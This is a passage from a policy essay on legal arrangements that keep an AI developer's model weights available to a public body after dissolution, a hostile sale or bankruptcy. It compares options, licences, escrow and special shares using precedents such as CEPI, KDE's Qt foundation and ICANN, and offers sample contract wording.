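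The record of both funders in the Covid-19 pandemic is less encouraging. The Gates Foundation had backed CureVac, BioNTech and Moderna on terms that promised global access. ImpactAlpha's *Linchpin of Gates Foundation’s health strategies, ‘global access agreements’ fail their COVID-19* concluded that these agreements appeared to have failed their biggest real-world test. Public Citizen complained that CEPI's contracts were not transparent enough to make the precise terms of its rights clear. CEPI says that large companies resist such rights and that the rights can be hard to use when funding runs short. A licence is also of little use without the necessary facilities, such as a factory to make a vaccine or a data centre to run a model.

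A clause also needs to work if the organisation holding the technology goes bankrupt. Fortune (2021) reported that CEPI was funding a Covid-19 vaccine from the American company Gritstone. Gritstone later went bankrupt, and one private bidder offered $21.25 million for assets that included dozens of patents, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bankrupt Shot-Maker Gritstone Sells Assets to Hercules, Others* (2024). It is not publicly clear whether CEPI kept any rights over them. The American rule that protects a bankrupt company's licensees covers trade secrets, so model weights should qualify if the developer has kept them secret, but might not if they have leaked.

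A developer can also promise a licence to everyone. Qt is a toolkit for building software that the volunteers who make the free KDE desktop depend on. In 1998 they and Qt's owner, Trolltech, created a foundation with the right to publish Qt under a very permissive licence if the owner stopped releasing a free edition. KDE and Qt's current owner now have two board members each, and KDE's votes break a tie. According to KDE, the agreements remain valid in a buy-out, merger or bankruptcy. They have survived three changes of owner, and Digia, which bought Qt in 2012, signed a letter accepting all the terms.

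The foundation's right mainly deters the owner from closing Qt, because competitors would then get the code. KDE e.V.'s *Changes in Qt offering and the KDE Free Qt Foundation* (2020) pointed to that right when changes to Qt's terms worried free-software developers. Its weakness is that the owner can wait up to 12 months before putting a new version under a free licence, and a leading AI model could be out of date by then. Threatening to release a model would also be irresponsible if the model were too dangerous to publish.

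### Escrow with a stand-by operator

In an escrow arrangement, an independent agent holds a current copy of the technology and releases it after a specified event. This solves a practical problem with licences, since a developer in trouble may be unable or unwilling to hand over the technology.

ICANN requires companies that run domain endings to deposit their data in escrow regularly, and it has operators ready to take over. ICANN's *Emergency Back-end Registry Operator* lists three organisations, in Canada, China and Britain, that can run the essential functions of most endings. The British one, Nominet, has run .wed since December 2017 and later took on .desi, .nowruz and four others.

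Escrow does not settle who ends up owning the asset. ICANN needed almost three years of mediation and arbitration to end its contract with the failed operator of the .wed internet domain. It then planned to give .wed to the highest qualified bidder and pay any surplus to the failed company, but years later it had not held the auction. An AI escrow therefore needs to be backed by a licence or option. Escrow also creates another copy of the weights that could be stolen, so the agent should hold them encrypted and someone else should hold the key.

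### One developer, three events

The developer from the earlier example has technology worth 900, cash of 100 and debts of 300. If the technology passes in kind, the cash covers only 100 of the debts, and someone has to pay the other 200. Suppose also that investors paid 250 for the developer's shares. In an ordinary sale, they would receive the 700 left after the debts.

Suppose the board decides on an orderly wind-up, and a public body has an option to buy the technology for the amount of the unpaid debts. The public body pays 200 for technology worth 900, and the investors get nothing. Few investors would agree to that. A compromise would add a capped return for investors to the price, for example twice the 250 they invested. The public body would then pay 700, of which 200 goes to creditors and 500 to investors.

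If the developer is a charity with no investors and the public body also receives its residual assets, even an option at full market price costs the public body only 200 in the end. The public body pays 900, the charity pays its debts, and the remaining 700 goes back to the public body. But the public body needs 900 in cash at the start.

**Hostile sale.** A commercial laboratory that the founders distrust offers 900. Under a right of first refusal, the public body must match that offer, instead of paying 700 under the option. A special share blocks the sale without any payment, but the developer still owes 300 and has only 100. A licence granted in advance gives the public body a usable copy, but the laboratory can still buy the original. If the licence reduced the laboratory's offer to 500, the investors would receive 300 instead of 700.

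If an insolvent developer owes 300, has only 100 in cash and cannot borrow the rest, the court may let it abandon the public body's option on the technology. The public body would then have only a claim for money and the chance to bid for the technology at auction. Separate ownership works much better here, because the developer never owned the technology, so it cannot be sold to pay the debts. But the creditors then recover only 100, unless the technology's owner chooses to pay the rest.

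| Device | Orderly wind-up | Hostile sale | Insolvency | Who bears the missing 200? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate owner | Public side keeps the technology | Public side keeps it | Public side keeps it, if the transfer was early enough | Creditors, unless the owner pays |
| Purchase option | Delivers it for 700 | Delivers it for 700 | Uncertain | The public body |
| Reversion of title | Delivers it | Delivers it, if a sale is a trigger | Doubtful, especially if insolvency is the trigger | The public body if it must clear the debts first, otherwise creditors |
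| Special share | Does not deliver it | Blocks the sale | Doubtful | Nobody until the debts fall due |
| Advance licence with escrow | Delivers a copy | Delivers a copy | Probably delivers a copy | Nobody, if the original still sells for at least 200 |

Investors and lenders would charge for these risks in advance. Suppose investors saw a one-in-five chance that the public body would use its option. If the option were priced at the debts alone, they would lose 700 when it was used, so their expected loss would be 140. Adding the capped return to the price would cut the loss to 200 and the expected loss to 40. Investors might ask for extra shares to make up for the expected loss.

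Lenders would worry most about separate ownership. If the chance of failure were still one in five and they recovered only a third of the loan after a failure, they would need about 17% in total interest to break even. They would probably demand a guarantee from the owner instead.

A new developer with a patient funder should therefore put ownership in a separate body. For a company that already has investors, the best combination is probably an option with a capped return, backed by an advance licence and escrow in case the option fails.

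### Sample wording

A lawyer would need to adapt this wording to the developer's legal form and country. The contract would define the capped return and name the monitor, recipient and substitutes.

> (1) "Technology" means the Company's model weights, code, data, patents and know-how, including later versions and all copies. (2) A Trigger is a decision to dissolve, an agreement to sell or exclusively license material Technology, a change of control, or notice that charitable status will end. (3) The Monitor shall certify a Trigger within ten days of it. The Recipient, or the next willing Substitute, then has 90 days to take the Technology in kind, paying only the Capped Return and any debts the Company's cash cannot cover. (4) Until then, the Company shall not transfer Technology. (5) From today the Recipient holds a permanent licence to run, study and secure the Technology, usable after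 a Trigger. An escrow agent shall hold current copies. (6) If nobody accepts, the Company may sell only to a buyer the Monitor approves. (7) Amendments need the Monitor's consent.

### Would it scare off investors?

The sample clause would deter some developers from accepting funding. An independent review found that CEPI got its best access terms for Covid-19 vaccines from smaller companies and universities. A funder's bargaining power presumably depends on how badly the other side needs its money. A start-up might accept the clause in return for an early grant, while a developer raising tens of billions of dollars could easily refuse.

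Evidence from special shares is slightly more reassuring. Fortune (2025) reported that the trade lawyer Anthony Rapa did not think the U.S. Steel deal would chill foreign investment, and that he expected governments to use such shares only in sensitive and complex cases. But a veto harms investors less than an option to take the company's main product. The capped return answers part of the objection. Investors hoping for a hundredfold gain will still go elsewhere, and a developer that cannot compete without them should probably settle for the licence and escrow alone.

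### Would it invite the state to seize the technology?

A government that would receive a model under the clause has a reason to cause the event that triggers the transfer. The Harvard dispute shows the risk of triggers based on paperwork. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Department of Commerce Initiates Bayh-Dole Compliance Review and Asserts March-In Proceeding Targeting* (2025), a breach of the rules may be enough for the government to take title to a patent, and the Department of Commerce began by reviewing all of Harvard's federally funded research. A hostile official with access to enough records will probably find a missed deadline.

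The sample wording is safer because its triggers are mostly decisions by the developer or its shareholders. The exception is the loss of charitable status, since a government can start proceedings to remove that status. If the recipient is a national agency, founders should limit that trigger to a final court ruling, even though the transfer would then happen later. The monitor should also be independent of the government. The payment to creditors and investors makes it more expensive for a government to trigger the clause on a pretext. No clause can stop a legislature from passing a law to take the model, but founders can avoid giving officials an easier way to take it.

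### Would the technology arrive too late?

Under the sample wording, the transfer could take 100 days. That is a long time for a leading model, but the recipient can use its licence and the escrow copy as soon as the triggering event occurs. The 90 days apply only to the purchase.

The wording provides no money to keep the developer running during those 90 days. Character.AI was losing money so fast before its bankruptcy auction that a wait that long would have cost it about as much as the winning bidder offered in cash. The developer's bond would have to cover this period, or the recipient would have to pay to keep the option open.

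A clause that takes effect only when a company closes will often transfer an old model, because companies tend to fail after they have fallen behind. That may be acceptable if the aim is to keep a dangerous system from careless owners, since an old model can still do damage. If the aim is public use, a rolling transfer would work better. The database company MariaDB created a software licence that lets owners restrict commercial use of each version for up to four years, after which the version becomes open source. An AI developer could similarly pass each model to the public body when it stops selling that model. Investors would lose little, and the public body would gain practice in securing and running models before it had to take over a current one.
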